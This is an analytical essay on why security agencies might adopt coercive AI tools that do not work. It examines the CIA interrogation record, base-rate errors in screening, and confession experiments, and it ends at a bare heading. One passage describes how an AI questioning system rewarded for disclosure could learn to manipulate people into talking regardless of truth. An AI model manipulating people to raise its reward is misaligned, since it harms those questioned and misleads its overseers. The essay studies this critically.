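# Why security agencies might adopt coercive AI tools that do not work

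## What does it mean for a coercive tool to work?

Coercive interrogation is questioning that uses pain, fear, deprivation or threats to make a person talk. Torture is one form of it. Intelligence and police services have kept using it long after some of their own officers came to doubt that it produced accurate information. Artificial intelligence (AI) offers these services other ways to find out what people know or intend, such as software meant to detect lies, programs that pick suspects out of a database, and chatbots that can argue with a person for hours. Some of these tools may do what their makers promise, but the history of interrogation gives some reason to worry that an agency would not notice the ones that don't, or would keep using them anyway.

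In 1988 Richard Stolz, who ran operations at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), testified that the agency rejected physical abuse partly because it had "historically proven to be ineffective". In January 1989 the CIA wrote to the Senate's intelligence committee that inhumane physical or psychological techniques "do not produce intelligence and will probably result in false answers". Both statements appear in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014; the Senate study). The CIA's inspector general wrote in 2004 that the agency had avoided interrogations before September 2001. As late as October 2001 the CIA's operations handbook ruled out any interrogation involving force or torture. Then in August 2002 Justice Department lawyers approved ten coercive techniques for use on a prisoner,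 Abu Zubaydah, and by 2007 the CIA had used what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques" on at least 39 people.

An agency told Congress that a method did not work, then adopted it thirteen years later. The ambiguity of the word "work" explains only part of this puzzle.

### Coercion, manipulation and surveillance

Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Force acts on the body, as when guards lock someone in a cell. A threat leaves the victim to decide but makes every option except one unbearable. Most theorists, Kiener reports, treat "coerce" as a success verb, so a robber whose victim refuses to pay has not coerced anyone. Others count the attempt as coercion. A study of whether coercion is effective needs to count failed attempts too, because otherwise coercion works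 by definition. Theorists also disagree about whether a threat must be wrongful to be coercive. A police officer who orders a gunman to disarm or be shot is making a legitimate threat, but in ordinary speech it is still coercion. The ordinary usage is helpful because it lets us ask how well a method works before settling whether anyone should use it.

Manipulation differs from coercion in what the target knows. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) roughly defines persuasion as influence that people are aware of and agree to, coercion as influence they are aware of but do not agree to, and manipulation as covert influence. It treats deception as a special case of manipulation and acknowledges that "covert" is ambiguous. A person may know that a system is running without knowing how it makes its decisions.

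Surveillance is organised, routine attention to the details of people's lives in order to protect, manage or steer them. It need not involve threats or tricks, but a security service that watches people also has the power to search them, refuse them entry or arrest them. The term "coercive AI tool" therefore covers any AI or statistical system that a security service uses to pressure, manipulate, screen or watch people who have not freely agreed to it.

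Coercive AI tools fall into three groups. Some assess truthfulness or intent by scoring a person's face, voice or pulse for signs that they are lying or mean harm. Some select or watch people by rating records for risk, matching faces against a list or tracing who telephones whom. Others influence what people say or do, as a chatbot would if an agency used it to question a detainee. An influence tool can lead a person to give a wrong answer, which is harder to spot than a lie detector's error because it comes from a person and sounds like testimony.

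Influence tools are a further complication because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a system can learn to manipulate people without anyone having designed it to, if manipulation raises the score that its training rewards. Their example is a language model trained on human approval, which has some incentive to win that approval by any available means. By the same reasoning, a questioning system rewarded for how much people told it would get better at making people talk, whether or not they told the truth.

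### Four meanings of "works"

A person who says that a coercive tool works may have any of four things in mind.

A coercive tool can work in four senses. The simplest is compliance: the target answers, signs the statement or sits down for the test. An officer can see this happen and report it the same evening. The second is accuracy, which means that the output is true. To check accuracy, an agency needs ground truth, or independent knowledge of the right answer, which in the case of a secret plot may arrive months later or never. The third is added value, which means that the output gave the agency something other methods would not have. That claim depends on what would have happened or come to light without the tool. The fourth is net benefit, which means that the gain exceeds the harm.

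A coercive tool can make a prisoner comply but fail by every other measure. Khalid Shaykh Mohammad, the chief planner of the September 11 attacks, talked while CIA officers were using the enhanced techniques on him. He made up some of what he told them, including stories about a man named Sayed Habib and Habib's brother. These stories added nothing to what the agency knew. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, they led the CIA to detain both men, neither of whom ever met the legal standard for detention. One fabrication doesn't settle what his interrogation as a whole produced, which the CIA and the Senate committee dispute, but it does show that an officer learns little from the mere fact that a prisoner is talking.

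Added value causes the most confusion of the four, because people use it in two senses without saying which they mean. In the weak sense, no other source had supplied the information, while in the strong sense, no other method would have. In its reply to the Senate study, the CIA (2013) rejected the claim that the programme had produced no unique intelligence. In the same memorandum, it took no position on whether it could have got the information by other means, and called the answer forever "unknowable". These positions are consistent only if "unique" has the weak sense. Justifying coercion requires the strong sense, because coercion adds nothing if the prisoner would have given the same information without it.

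It is fair to call the effect of coercion on a single prisoner "unknowable", because nobody can interrogate the same person twice from the same starting point. That is a much weaker excuse for software that processes thousands of people, because an agency could compare what it finds with the tool and without it.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) collected telephone records in bulk, which gave it accurate data but made no demonstrated difference to any outcome. Unlike in the Habib case, nobody complained that the records were fabricated. A review group looked for added value in the strong sense. According to its report, as quoted by the law and policy site Just Security, the group found no case in which the NSA could confidently say that events would have gone differently without the programme.

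Agencies try to measure value, but they mostly measure output, use and expert opinion. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Its *Processes for Assessing the Efficacy and Value of Intelligence Programs* (2016) describes an annual review that counts the reports each collection system generates and the number of times other intelligence products cite them. Surveys then ask experts to divide an imaginary sum, such as a thousand coins, among the systems they think most valuable. These methods make some sense, because counting foiled plots would miss a programme that gradually reveals how a group raises money, and counting reports alone would miss one that produces a few superb reports a year. But a false report that everyone believed would raise a system's citation count and survey score just as a true one would.

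European data protection law offers a rough checklist for judging net benefit. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS 2020) sets out eight steps for assessing a measure that processes personal data. The measure must be effective and the least intrusive option, which is close to requiring both accuracy and added value. If it meets both conditions, the assessor then weighs the importance of the aim against the intrusion, so an accurate tool that adds something new can still fail. The intrusion depends on how many people the measure affects, which data it takes and for how long, and whether the data would allow someone to draw precise conclusions about their private lives.

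A coercive tool can harm security as well as rights. The standard example is the polygraph, a lie detector that records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning. According to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the scientific evidence, overconfidence in the polygraph can lead officials to relax their other precautions, and an agency can lose skilled staff because of false accusations.

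### Information is only one purpose

All of this assumes that the agency wants information, but it may want something else. The United Nations' *Convention Against Torture and Other Cruel Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984) defines torture partly by its purposes, which include getting information or a confession, punishing someone, intimidating or coercing the victim or a third person, and discrimination of any kind. A method that is useless for getting information can still be very good at frightening people. It can also produce a signed confession for an official who needs one, whether or not the person who signs it did what they admit to. A false confession closes the case as well as a true one until somebody checks it.

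The polygraph is a milder case of a tool whose usefulness differs from its accuracy. The National Research Council judged it too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees, but thought it probably had some use in deterring misconduct and eliciting admissions. The council attributed this usefulness to people's belief in the test rather than its accuracy. The evidence is thin (field reports and indirect research), but the mechanism is plausible, since an employee who thinks the machine can detect lies may admit misconduct before the test begins. Some agencies appeared to set the pass mark so low that few people failed, which gives up most of the detection but may keep some of the deterrence.

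A tool that fails at its official job may still be useful to an agency if people make admissions because they believe it is accurate. This gives the agency a motive not to examine the tool's accuracy, since publishing an error rate would damage that belief.

### Base rates

When a tool screens large numbers of people, even a true statement about its accuracy can be very misleading because of the base rate, the share of people screened who are what the tool is meant to detect.

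If a test gives the right answer 90% of the time for both hostile and innocent people, and 10 of the 10,000 people screened are hostile, it flags 9 of the hostile people. It also flags 10% of the 9,990 innocent people, which makes 999 false positives.

| | Hostile | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 999 | 1,008 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 8,991 | 8,992 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

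Of the 1,008 people flagged, 9 are hostile, or 0.9%. The general formula, a form of Bayes' theorem, is

P(hostile, given a flag) = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is the base rate, s is the share of hostile people whom the test flags, and f is the share of innocent people whom it flags. Here b is 0.001, s is 0.9 and f is 0.1, so the result is 0.0009 ÷ 0.1008, or about 0.009.

The seller of this test could truthfully advertise it as 90% accurate, although a test that flagged nobody would be right 99.9% of the time. If the same test were given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, it would flag 4,500 guilty people and 500 innocent ones, so nine in ten flags would be correct. Its flags are more reliable in this setting because a much larger share of the people tested are guilty. This is why the National Research Council warned that someone satisfied with the polygraph in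 criminal investigations should not assume that it suits security screening.

The Council considered a similar case of 10 spies among 10,000 employees. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than it expected any polygraph to achieve in the field. (The index measures how well a test separates the two groups across all possible pass marks, not how often it is right.) If the pass mark is strict enough to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If it is loose enough that only 39 loyal employees fail, 8 of the 10 spies pass. Changing the pass mark reduces one type of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a more accurate test.

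If an agency wanted at least half of its flags to be correct, a test that still caught 9 of the 10 hostile people could wrongly flag no more than 9 of the 9,990 innocent people. The test would therefore have to clear more than 99.9% of innocent people.

A flag in the worked case is informative, since it raises the chance that a person is hostile from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 112. Doctors also screen with imperfect tests, but as the National Research Council observed, they can do so when a more accurate follow-up test exists, and the polygraph has none. If the same sort of test were repeated on the 1,008 flagged people and its errors were independent the second time, about 8 hostile and 100 innocent people would remain flagged. But a person whose nerves caused a false flag the first time will probably be flagged again, so a repeat would help less than that. In practice, an agency can also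 put only rough bounds on its base rate, so it cannot say exactly how many of its flags are wrong.

Much therefore depends on what officers do with a flag. If they quietly check some records, 999 innocent people lose a little privacy. If they bring the flagged people in and question them under pressure, they will do this to 111 innocent people for every hostile one. Innocent people can offer only denials and, after long enough, false information they make up.

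## Did the CIA's coercive interrogations produce accurate intelligence?

Most of what the public knows about the results of the CIA's programme comes from a study by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which concluded that the enhanced interrogation techniques were not an effective way to get accurate information or cooperation. Committee staff spent almost four years reading more than six million pages of CIA cables, emails, memoranda and reports. They counted at least 119 prisoners, including the 39 known to have undergone the techniques. The committee approved the study in December 2012 by nine votes to six. Most of its roughly 6,700 pages are still secret.

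The committee's staff interviewed nobody because the Justice Department was investigating CIA officers for possible crimes, and the CIA therefore would not instruct its employees to talk to the committee. Feinstein (2014) gave this explanation in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*, a speech she made as the committee's chairman on the day the summary came out. The staff relied instead on interviews that the CIA's inspector general and its oral history programme had already conducted, including some with George Tenet, the CIA director when the interrogation programme began.

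The dissenting senators thought this was not enough. Chambliss, Burr and colleagues (2014), in *Minority Views*, noted that prosecutors closed their case in August 2012, so the committee had more than three months to call witnesses before the vote. Coburn, Chambliss and colleagues, in *Additional Minority Views*, contrasted the study with the committee's 2004 inquiry into intelligence on Iraqi weapons. For that inquiry, staff interviewed more than 200 officers, some four times, and the committee backed the result unanimously.

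The missing interviews matter more for some questions than for others. Documents are good evidence of the order of events, including what a prisoner said on which day and what the CIA already had in its files, but poor evidence of whether any analyst had noticed the file or why the prisoner talked. The staff also saw intelligence from other sources, such as intercepted calls, only where papers about the prisoners mentioned it. The committee expected that fuller access would have revealed even more information that the CIA already held. That is likely, but fuller access might also have revealed operations that depended on something a prisoner said.

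### Counting reports

Seven of the 39 prisoners produced no intelligence reports, which the committee offered as evidence that the techniques did not work. Chambliss and colleagues responded that the other 32 (82%) did produce reports, compared with 46 of the 80 prisoners (57.5%) on whom the CIA did not use the techniques. The 39 also accounted for 4,266 of the 5,874 reports based on a single prisoner's statements, an average of about 109 for each coerced prisoner, compared with about 20 for each of the others.

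These numbers are weak evidence that coercion worked. The CIA tended to coerce prisoners it thought knew a lot. Khalid Shaykh Mohammad and Abu Zubaydah alone supplied 1,597 of the reports, and would presumably have supplied the most under any kind of questioning. Counting reports by prisoner also credits coercion with whatever a prisoner said before it began, and gives false reports the same weight as true ones. The senators admitted that the figures could not measure the value of the intelligence, and thought they showed mainly that the CIA was good at picking prisoners who knew something. The committee's seven failures are equally weak evidence that coercion did not work.

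The evidence on lying has a similar gap. The committee found that several prisoners invented information during or after the techniques, including about the threats that the CIA ranked highest. Chambliss and colleagues then checked 15 prisoners who had produced reports without the techniques, and found that 11 of them had also lied to or misled their questioners. So prisoners lie even without coercion, but neither side measured whether coerced prisoners lied more often or in ways that were harder to catch.

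### The twenty successes

The CIA preferred to defend the programme with examples of plots it had stopped and terrorists it had caught. The committee reviewed 20 of the most frequent and prominent examples and judged all of them wrong in fundamental respects. In some cases, it found no link between the success and anything a prisoner had said during or after the techniques. In the rest, it found that the CIA or another American agency already had the information from someone else, or that the prisoner had given it before the techniques began. Feinstein also said that some of the plots did not exist or posed no real threat.

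The committee took this standard from the CIA, which had told the White House and the Justice Department that the techniques produced intelligence that was "otherwise unavailable". The tests are a fair check of that claim, because information already in a file is available. But they can understate how useful the intelligence was, because a second source can turn a rumour into something officers will act on. Chambliss and colleagues objected that the method ignored corroboration, even where a prisoner explained why an old report mattered. They would have judged the techniques by captures, disrupted plots and a better understanding of terrorist networks. Those measures would overstate the techniques' value by crediting them with everything useful a prisoner said, whether or not the techniques made him say it.

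Some of the CIA's claims were false. The agency told its inspector general that Mohammad, as a result of the techniques, had helped lead it to a sleeper agent named Saleh al-Marri. But the authorities had arrested al-Marri in December 2001, and Mohammad was not captured until March 2003. The CIA later conceded the mistake. According to Chambliss and colleagues, Mohammad did identify al-Marri from a photograph and describe his mission, which helped the prosecution. That may well be true, but it does not support the claim that Mohammad helped the CIA find al-Marri.

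### José Padilla and the dirty bomb

In March 2005 the CIA prepared a briefing for Vice President Dick Cheney that listed plots its techniques had helped to disrupt. One was a plan by the American citizen José Padilla and an accomplice to set off a radioactive "dirty bomb" in the Washington area. The briefing named Abu Zubaydah as the source.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence traced the plan to a satirical internet article with instructions for enriching uranium by swinging it in a bucket around one's head for 45 minutes. Padilla and his accomplice seem to have taken the article seriously, but Abu Zubaydah and Mohammad did not. Mohammad instead gave Padilla money to blow up apartment buildings with natural gas. American intelligence agencies judged the plots infeasible.

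By the committee's account, the CIA's claim fails both tests. A foreign government had warned the CIA about Padilla first. Eight days later, in April 2002, Abu Zubaydah described two men and their plan to agents of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) who were trying to build rapport with him. He did not give the men's real names. The CIA did not start using the Justice Department's approved techniques until August.

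Senator Chambliss and his colleagues argued that it was absurd to say enhanced techniques had played no role in getting Abu Zubaydah to describe Padilla, because nobody could separate the effect of rapport from the effect of exhaustion. The CIA had begun to keep him awake on 15 April, the day he left hospital. When he described Padilla, on the night of 20 to 21 April, he had gone without sleep for 126.5 of the previous 136 hours. He was also naked and on a liquid diet. The Justice Department later listed sleep deprivation, nudity and control of diet as enhanced techniques. That same night, the FBI agents gave him a towel, brought in tea and Coke, and chatted with him, and by morning he was cooperating.

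The senators are right that Abu Zubaydah had been deprived of sleep in April 2002. The committee replied in a footnote that he had slept shortly before the agents raised the subject, and that the agents themselves used only rapport, but a short sleep does not undo the effects of five days of deprivation. The senators' argument does not, however, support their conclusion that the episode backed the CIA's claims about its techniques. If nobody can separate the effects of sleep deprivation from those of rapport, the Padilla case is no better evidence for one than for the other. The Cheney briefing had also credited "DOJ-authorized" techniques, but the Department of Justice had not yet authorised any in April 2002. And the foreign warning came before Abu Zubaydah's information, whichever account of April is correct.

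### Bin Laden's courier

American forces killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011 after the CIA followed one of his couriers, known as Abu Ahmad al-Kuwaiti, to a compound in Pakistan. Within days, former officials credited the interrogation programme. Michael Mukasey, a former attorney general, wrote that Mohammad "broke like a dam" under techniques that included waterboarding, a form of controlled drowning, and eventually gave up the courier's nickname. But according to CIA records cited by the committee, Mohammad first spoke about al-Kuwaiti in May 2003, about six weeks after the techniques had ended, when interrogators confronted him with what another prisoner had said. He then played down the courier's importance for years.

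The CIA's written response to the committee made a more careful case than Mukasey did, and the minority senators quoted and built on it.

| | Senate Select Committee on Intelligence | CIA response | Chambliss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the CIA held by the end of 2002 | A phone number, an email address and several reports that tied al-Kuwaiti to bin Laden, none of them from CIA prisoners | Too little to tell him apart from many other associates of bin Laden | Records that lay unnoticed in a database for five years |
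| Hassan Ghul, an al-Qaeda operative | Gave the most accurate account of any CIA prisoner, before the techniques | Speculated before the techniques and gave more concrete details after them | Became more specific after the techniques |
| Senior prisoners who denied or played down the link | Withheld and invented information in spite of the techniques | Mohammad lied even after the techniques | Their lies showed analysts how much the courier mattered |

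The evidence about the old records favors the committee's account. In June 2002 a prisoner held by a foreign government said that al-Kuwaiti often travelled to meet bin Laden, and in August another called him one of bin Laden's few close associates. No CIA prisoner mentioned him until 2003. The CIA replied that the phone and email address produced no leads because he had stopped using them. But in October 2013 it acknowledged that it had kept recordings of his voice from that phone. According to the committee, analysts compared those recordings with newer ones in 2009 and concluded that a man in a particular part of Pakistan was probably al-Kuwaiti.

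But part of the senators' point still holds. Analysts may not know about a report in their database, and Chambliss and colleagues cited CIA accounts in which prisoners' statements prompted the search that found the old reports. Interviews with the analysts would have helped clarify this.

Ghul is the most revealing case because he talked both before and after the CIA used the techniques on him. A former CIA officer recalled that he sat in a safe house drinking tea when Kurdish officials first questioned him. During two days in January 2004 at a CIA site where nobody used the techniques on him, he provided material for at least 21 intelligence reports. "He sang like a tweetie bird," another officer told the inspector general. Ghul called al-Kuwaiti bin Laden's "closest assistant" and correctly guessed that bin Laden was living in a house with a family somewhere in Pakistan, with few guards.

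The CIA then moved Ghul to another site, stripped him, and kept him standing and awake with his hands above his head. The interrogators wrote that he thought there were limits to what they could do to him, and that they wanted to change his expectations. Afterwards he said that al-Kuwaiti had carried a letter from bin Laden to Abu Faraj al-Libi, a senior al-Qaeda figure, in late 2003. The CIA correctly considered this more concrete than what he had said before. But his answers had already filled 21 reports in two days, and he might have said more on the third day without coercion.

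Ghul's description of Shkai, a valley in Pakistan where al-Qaeda's leaders had taken refuge, is a similar case. He did not point out the exact places where he had met them until after the CIA used the techniques on him, and the CIA counted this as a gain. But the committee found that nobody had shown him the drawings of Shkai before then.

The senators argue that even the prisoners' lies were useful. Mohammad said that al-Kuwaiti had retired, and Abu Zubaydah and Abu Faraj denied knowing him. Analysts reasoned that al-Kuwaiti must be important if otherwise cooperative prisoners lied about him, and they seem to have been right. But they needed a truer account to compare the lies with, and the best one came from Ghul before the CIA used the techniques on him. The argument is also an odd defence of the techniques, which were meant to stop prisoners from withholding information.

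Ammar al-Baluchi, a captured al-Qaeda operative, is a better example for the defenders. Chambliss and colleagues believed that he was the first prisoner to describe al-Kuwaiti as a courier for bin Laden, and that he did so during a period of coercive interrogation in May 2003. But according to the committee's chronology, al-Baluchi admitted on the third of four days under the techniques that he had made things up the day before. He then said that a brother of al-Kuwaiti was going to take over as bin Laden's courier. In June he reported rumours that al-Kuwaiti himself was a courier, and in January 2004 he took that back. Some of what he said was true, but an officer who had only al-Baluchi's word could not have known which version to believe.

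After the raid, the CIA gave the committee a chart of prisoners who had linked al-Kuwaiti to bin Laden. The CIA had used the techniques on nine of them. The committee found that five of the nine, including al-Baluchi and Ghul, had provided information about al-Kuwaiti before the CIA used the techniques on them. Three others gave accounts that the CIA considered fabricated. The ninth, Abu Zubaydah, offered some speculation in 2005, three years after the CIA waterboarded him.

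### What the defenders can still claim

The minority senators examined 17 of the 20 cases, and in at least one the committee's language was too strong. The committee found "no connection" between what Abu Zubaydah said and the capture of Ramzi bin al-Shibh, one of the organisers of the September 11 attacks. Chambliss and colleagues traced the capture to something Abu Zubaydah said on 20 August 2002, during the weeks when the CIA was using the techniques on him. He explained that if he were free he would look for his old associates through a man who knew Hassan Ghul. The CIA asked Pakistan to question this man again. Further interviews led the police to an apartment complex, where they arrested two men on 10 September, and one of them revealed a set of safe houses. The police raided the houses the next day and found bin al-Shibh, whom they had not been looking for.

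That is a connection, though luck played a large part in it. But the Pakistani police had already raided the same man's home in early July without Abu Zubaydah's help. His statement gave them a reason to go back, though they might have done so anyway.

Three CIA directors defended the programme in much broader terms. Tenet said the techniques had saved many lives and that he did not believe the information could have come any other way. Porter Goss told the committee that the programme had produced incredible information, and Michael Hayden called it the most successful programme American intelligence was running. The directors had seen secret intelligence that the committee had not, but they were also defending a programme they had run. Coburn and colleagues added that thousands of analysts had used reports from prisoners to build a picture of al-Qaeda when the United States knew little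 about it. This is a good argument for questioning prisoners but a poor one for coercing them, because the same senators noted that most of the interrogations involved no enhanced techniques and that brutality "does not guarantee good intelligence".

John Brennan, who became CIA director in 2013, took a narrower position. In the CIA's 2013 memorandum, he wrote that it was unknowable whether other means would have produced the same intelligence. At a press conference in December 2014, he went further by declining to say that the techniques had worked. According to Roll Call's *CIA Director*, he said that the prisoners had provided useful information after the techniques were used, but that the "cause and effect relationship" was in his view unknowable.

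If he was right that cause and effect are unknowable, the committee had no basis for stating flatly that the techniques were ineffective, although it could still say that the CIA's examples did not show them to be effective. His view does much more damage to the CIA's earlier claims, which depended on knowing what would have happened without the techniques. In 2004 its head of operations wrote that without them, America and its allies would have suffered major attacks with hundreds or thousands of casualties. In 2009 its officers told a new director that "most, if not all" of the timely intelligence from the programme would not have come to light by other means.

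Many of the disagreements between the two sides are factual, and documents can settle quite a few of them. They show, for example, that Abu Zubaydah was short of sleep when he described Padilla, and that Ghul identified the courier before the CIA coerced him. Settling whether analysts had understood the old reports about al-Kuwaiti requires witnesses as well as files. Other disagreements are about what would have happened without coercion, such as whether Ghul would still have mentioned the letter, or whether Abu Zubaydah would have talked sooner if he had been allowed to sleep. No archive can settle those. The CIA needed an answer more than its critics did, because it had justified the techniques as necessary. But Brennan admitted that the agency had never carried out a thorough and independent analysis of their effectiveness.

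### The cost of a false answer

Even an accurate list of successes leaves out the harm done by false answers. The best-known example is Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, who had run a training camp in Afghanistan. (He was not related to Abu Faraj al-Libi; the name means "the Libyan".) After his capture in late 2001, the United States handed him over to Egypt. Under interrogation there, he falsely said that Iraq had trained members of al-Qaeda to use chemical and biological weapons. The US Defense Intelligence Agency doubted him as early as February 2002, because his story lacked detail and he might have been deliberately misleading his questioners. In February 2003, a month before the United States invaded Iraq, Colin Powell, the secretary of state, nevertheless presented the claim to the United Nations Security Council as part of the case against Iraq.

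In early 2004, when he was back in American custody, al-Libi withdrew his claim that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members in chemical and biological weapons. He said that his interrogators had shut him in a small box and beaten him, and that he had told them what they wanted to hear. The CIA recalled its reports of the claim, and American investigators in Iraq found no evidence of this training.

Al-Libi made the claim in foreign custody, so it is not evidence against the CIA's own techniques. No one can show that it changed the decision to go to war, for which the government gave several other reasons. Tenet later wrote that the CIA did not know which of al-Libi's two stories was true. But the case exposes a weakness in the CIA's favourite measure of success, which is whether the intelligence was "otherwise unavailable". A false story from a single prisoner can easily meet that standard, because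 other sources will rarely report something that never happened.

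## What do experiments, archives and formal models show about coercive questioning?

Psychologists can compare ways of questioning people more rigorously in a laboratory than anyone could in the CIA's prisons, because they decide who is guilty and can assign the style of questioning at random. But they cannot hurt or seriously frighten people, so the methods they test are far milder than the CIA's.

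### The cheating experiment

Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005), in *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, recruited 330 undergraduates, supposedly for a study of how individuals and teams make decisions. Each student solved logic problems with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. They could discuss some problems but had to solve others alone. In about half of the sessions, the partner asked for help with a problem they had to solve alone, and any student who gave an answer broke the rules. In every session, an experimenter who did not know whether the partner had asked for help then accused the student of sharing answers. He said the professor in charge was upset and might treat the matter as cheating, and asked the student to sign a confession.

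The experimenters varied two tactics. One, minimisation, was to express sympathy and offer excuses, such as saying that the student surely hadn't realised how serious it was. The other was to offer a deal, in which a student who signed would only have to come back for another session without credit, while one who refused would have to face the professor.

| Tactic | Guilty students who confessed | Innocent students who confessed | Ratio |
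|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46% | 6% | 7.67 |
| Deal | 72% | 14% | 5.14 |
| Minimisation | 81% | 18% | 4.50 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.02 |

The ratio is the guilty students' confession rate divided by the innocent students' rate. When neither tactic was used, it was 46 ÷ 6, or 7.67, so a guilty student was almost eight times as likely to confess as an innocent one. The deal cut the ratio by a third, minimisation cut it by 41%, and the two together cut it by 74%. Using both tactics nearly doubled the confession rate among guilty students but multiplied it by seven among innocent students.

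The likelihood that a confession is true also depends on the share of suspects who are guilty. If police questioned 100 suspects, half of them guilty, and got the same confession rates, 88% of the confessions would be true with neither tactic and 67% with both. If only 10 of the 100 were guilty, the figures would be 46% and 18%. An agency that arrests people on weak evidence would collect more false confessions than true ones even without pressure, and pressure would make this much worse.

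The ratios are imprecise because the groups were small. The analysis covered 296 students in eight groups of about 37, so a false confession rate of 6% is about two people. Two more false confessions in that group would have cut the ratio from 7.67 to roughly 4. The evidence that each tactic raised confessions overall is much clearer. The researchers found no statistically reliable sign that the tactics affected guilty and innocent students differently.

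### Pooling the experiments

In 2012 Christian Meissner and colleagues pooled the existing studies in a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration. The experiments suggested that both accusing suspects and patiently gathering information from them produced more true confessions than simply asking, but that accusing them also produced more false ones. The reviewers warned against strong claims because they had few studies. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) updated the laboratory part of the review with 81 effect sizes from 29 experiments.

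Catlin and colleagues compared three ways of questioning suspects. An accusatorial interrogator assumes the suspect is guilty and tries to get a confession by rejecting denials, bluffing about evidence or making the offence sound minor. The standard example is the Reid Technique, the method most commonly taught to American police. Rapport-based interviewing, which they call information-gathering, aims for a full account rather than a confession. Under the PEACE model, used in Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Norway, the interviewer prepares, builds rapport, explains the ground rules, lets the person give an account and tests it against the evidence. In direct questioning, the control condition, the interviewer simply asks whether the person did it.

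The table gives odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio above 1 means the method named first produced more confessions. If the interval includes 1, the difference could be due to chance.

| Comparison | True confessions | False confessions |
|---|---|---|
| Accusatorial against rapport-based | 0.55 (0.29 to 1.05) | 4.41 (1.77 to 10.97) |
| Rapport-based against direct | 2.43 (1.29 to 4.59) | 0.69 (0.27 to 1.78) |
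| Accusatorial against direct | about 1.3 (implied by the rows above) | 3.03 (1.83 to 5.02) |

If direct questioning got confessions from 50 of 100 guilty people and 10 of 100 innocent ones, then on these estimates rapport-based interviewing would get them from 71 of the guilty and 7 of the innocent. Accusatorial questioning would get them from 57 of the guilty and 25 of the innocent. Accusatorial questioning therefore produces few more true confessions than direct questioning, but many more false ones.

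The evidence on false confessions is stronger than the evidence on true confessions. Twenty experiments compared accusatorial with direct questioning, and Catlin and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate, though researchers may have left some unwelcome results unpublished. Only five experiments compared how accusatorial and rapport-based methods affect true confessions, and the certainty of that evidence is low. Most of the participants were American students.

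The experiments also don't show that being nice is enough to protect innocent people. In one that the review covers, students told that what happened was only an accident were more than four times as likely to confess falsely as students told how much damage they had done. In another, a friendly interviewer got more false confessions than a stern one. Catlin and colleagues point out that rapport becomes a form of minimisation if the interviewer misleads people into thinking that he is on their side. Innocent people seem to be safer with an interviewer who has not already decided that they are guilty and is trying to find out what happened.

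The psychology behind these results probably carries over to secret prisons to some extent. After several days of intense interrogation, an American named Medell Banks falsely confessed that his estranged wife's baby had been born alive and buried near his property. Doctors later established that she could not have been pregnant. The prospect of facing an annoyed professor can push innocent students towards a false confession, so pain and fear are unlikely to make prisoners less prone to one.

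But the experiments measure confessions, and intelligence officers mostly want names and places. An innocent person who signs a confession still cannot supply the address of a real safe house. Visiting a false address may also expose it, whereas a false confession can survive a trial. In one study that Catlin and colleagues describe, police officers who watched recordings of prisoners' true and false confessions were no better than students at judging which were true, though they were more confident.

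### Interviews with real suspects

Field studies involve real suspects, but researchers usually do not know who is guilty. When Meissner and colleagues pooled field studies in 2012, both accusatorial and rapport-based methods produced more confessions than direct questioning, but nobody knew how many of the confessions were true. Catlin and colleagues left field studies out of the update for that reason.

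Laurence and Emily Alison, psychologists at the University of Liverpool, have observed interrogations of terrorism suspects. In a 2013 study with three colleagues, they found that even mild sarcasm did harm. In a comment published with Schiemann's *Tortured Logic* (2017), a game-theory analysis of torture, they wrote that in countless hours of interrogations they had only seen rapport work. They offered to change their minds if defenders of enhanced interrogation supplied recordings of it working, but none had done so.

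This is useful evidence about how officers should talk to dangerous people, who might be expected to dismiss attempts at rapport. It is weaker evidence about torture, because the Alisons could only compare better interviewing with worse. As observers, they also could not assign suspects to interviewers at random. Suspects who already want to talk make it easier for officers to be pleasant, which may explain some of the link between rapport and disclosure.

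Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2014) interviewed practitioners and detainees, and their results also favoured rapport. However, people's memories of why they talked are not a controlled comparison, and not all such accounts support that conclusion. Of 31 former detainees who told scholars that they had worked against Saddam Hussein's regime in Iraq, 12 said that they had given accurate information under torture. That is too many to dismiss, but the figure leaves out what the regime's innocent prisoners said, which interrogators also had to act on.

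### Can a tortured prisoner remember?

In *Why Torture Doesn't Work* (2015), the neuroscientist Shane O'Mara argued that extreme pain, cold, fear and lack of sleep impair the brain's ability to retrieve memories of events, and that severe stress may damage the tissue that retrieval depends on. This contradicts interrogators' assumption that the prisoner remembers the truth and only needs a reason to tell it. The prisoner also has an intense desire to keep talking, because talking may hold off the pain, so he talks more even as his memory gets worse.

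The experiments closest to real coercive questioning use volunteers. The psychiatrist Charles Morgan tested methods from the US military's course on surviving capture and found that they made eyewitness identification less reliable. In O'Mara's own experiment, simulated waterboarding increased the recall of false memories. Sleep researchers have found that tired people are at high risk of making false statements and that a questioner may plant a false memory in them.

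Volunteers know that the ordeal will end and that nobody means to injure them, so real prisoners are probably worse off. But an experiment on recognising faces is only indirect evidence about a prisoner with secrets. He may forget who came to a meeting in March but still know his brother's name or the town where he lived for two years. Abu Zubaydah described José Padilla after five days with very little sleep. O'Mara's argument is strongest for details of particular events, which interrogators often want. It gives a reason to distrust even a prisoner who has stopped resisting, but it does not show that a tortured person can never supply a correct fact.

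### The Inquisition's files

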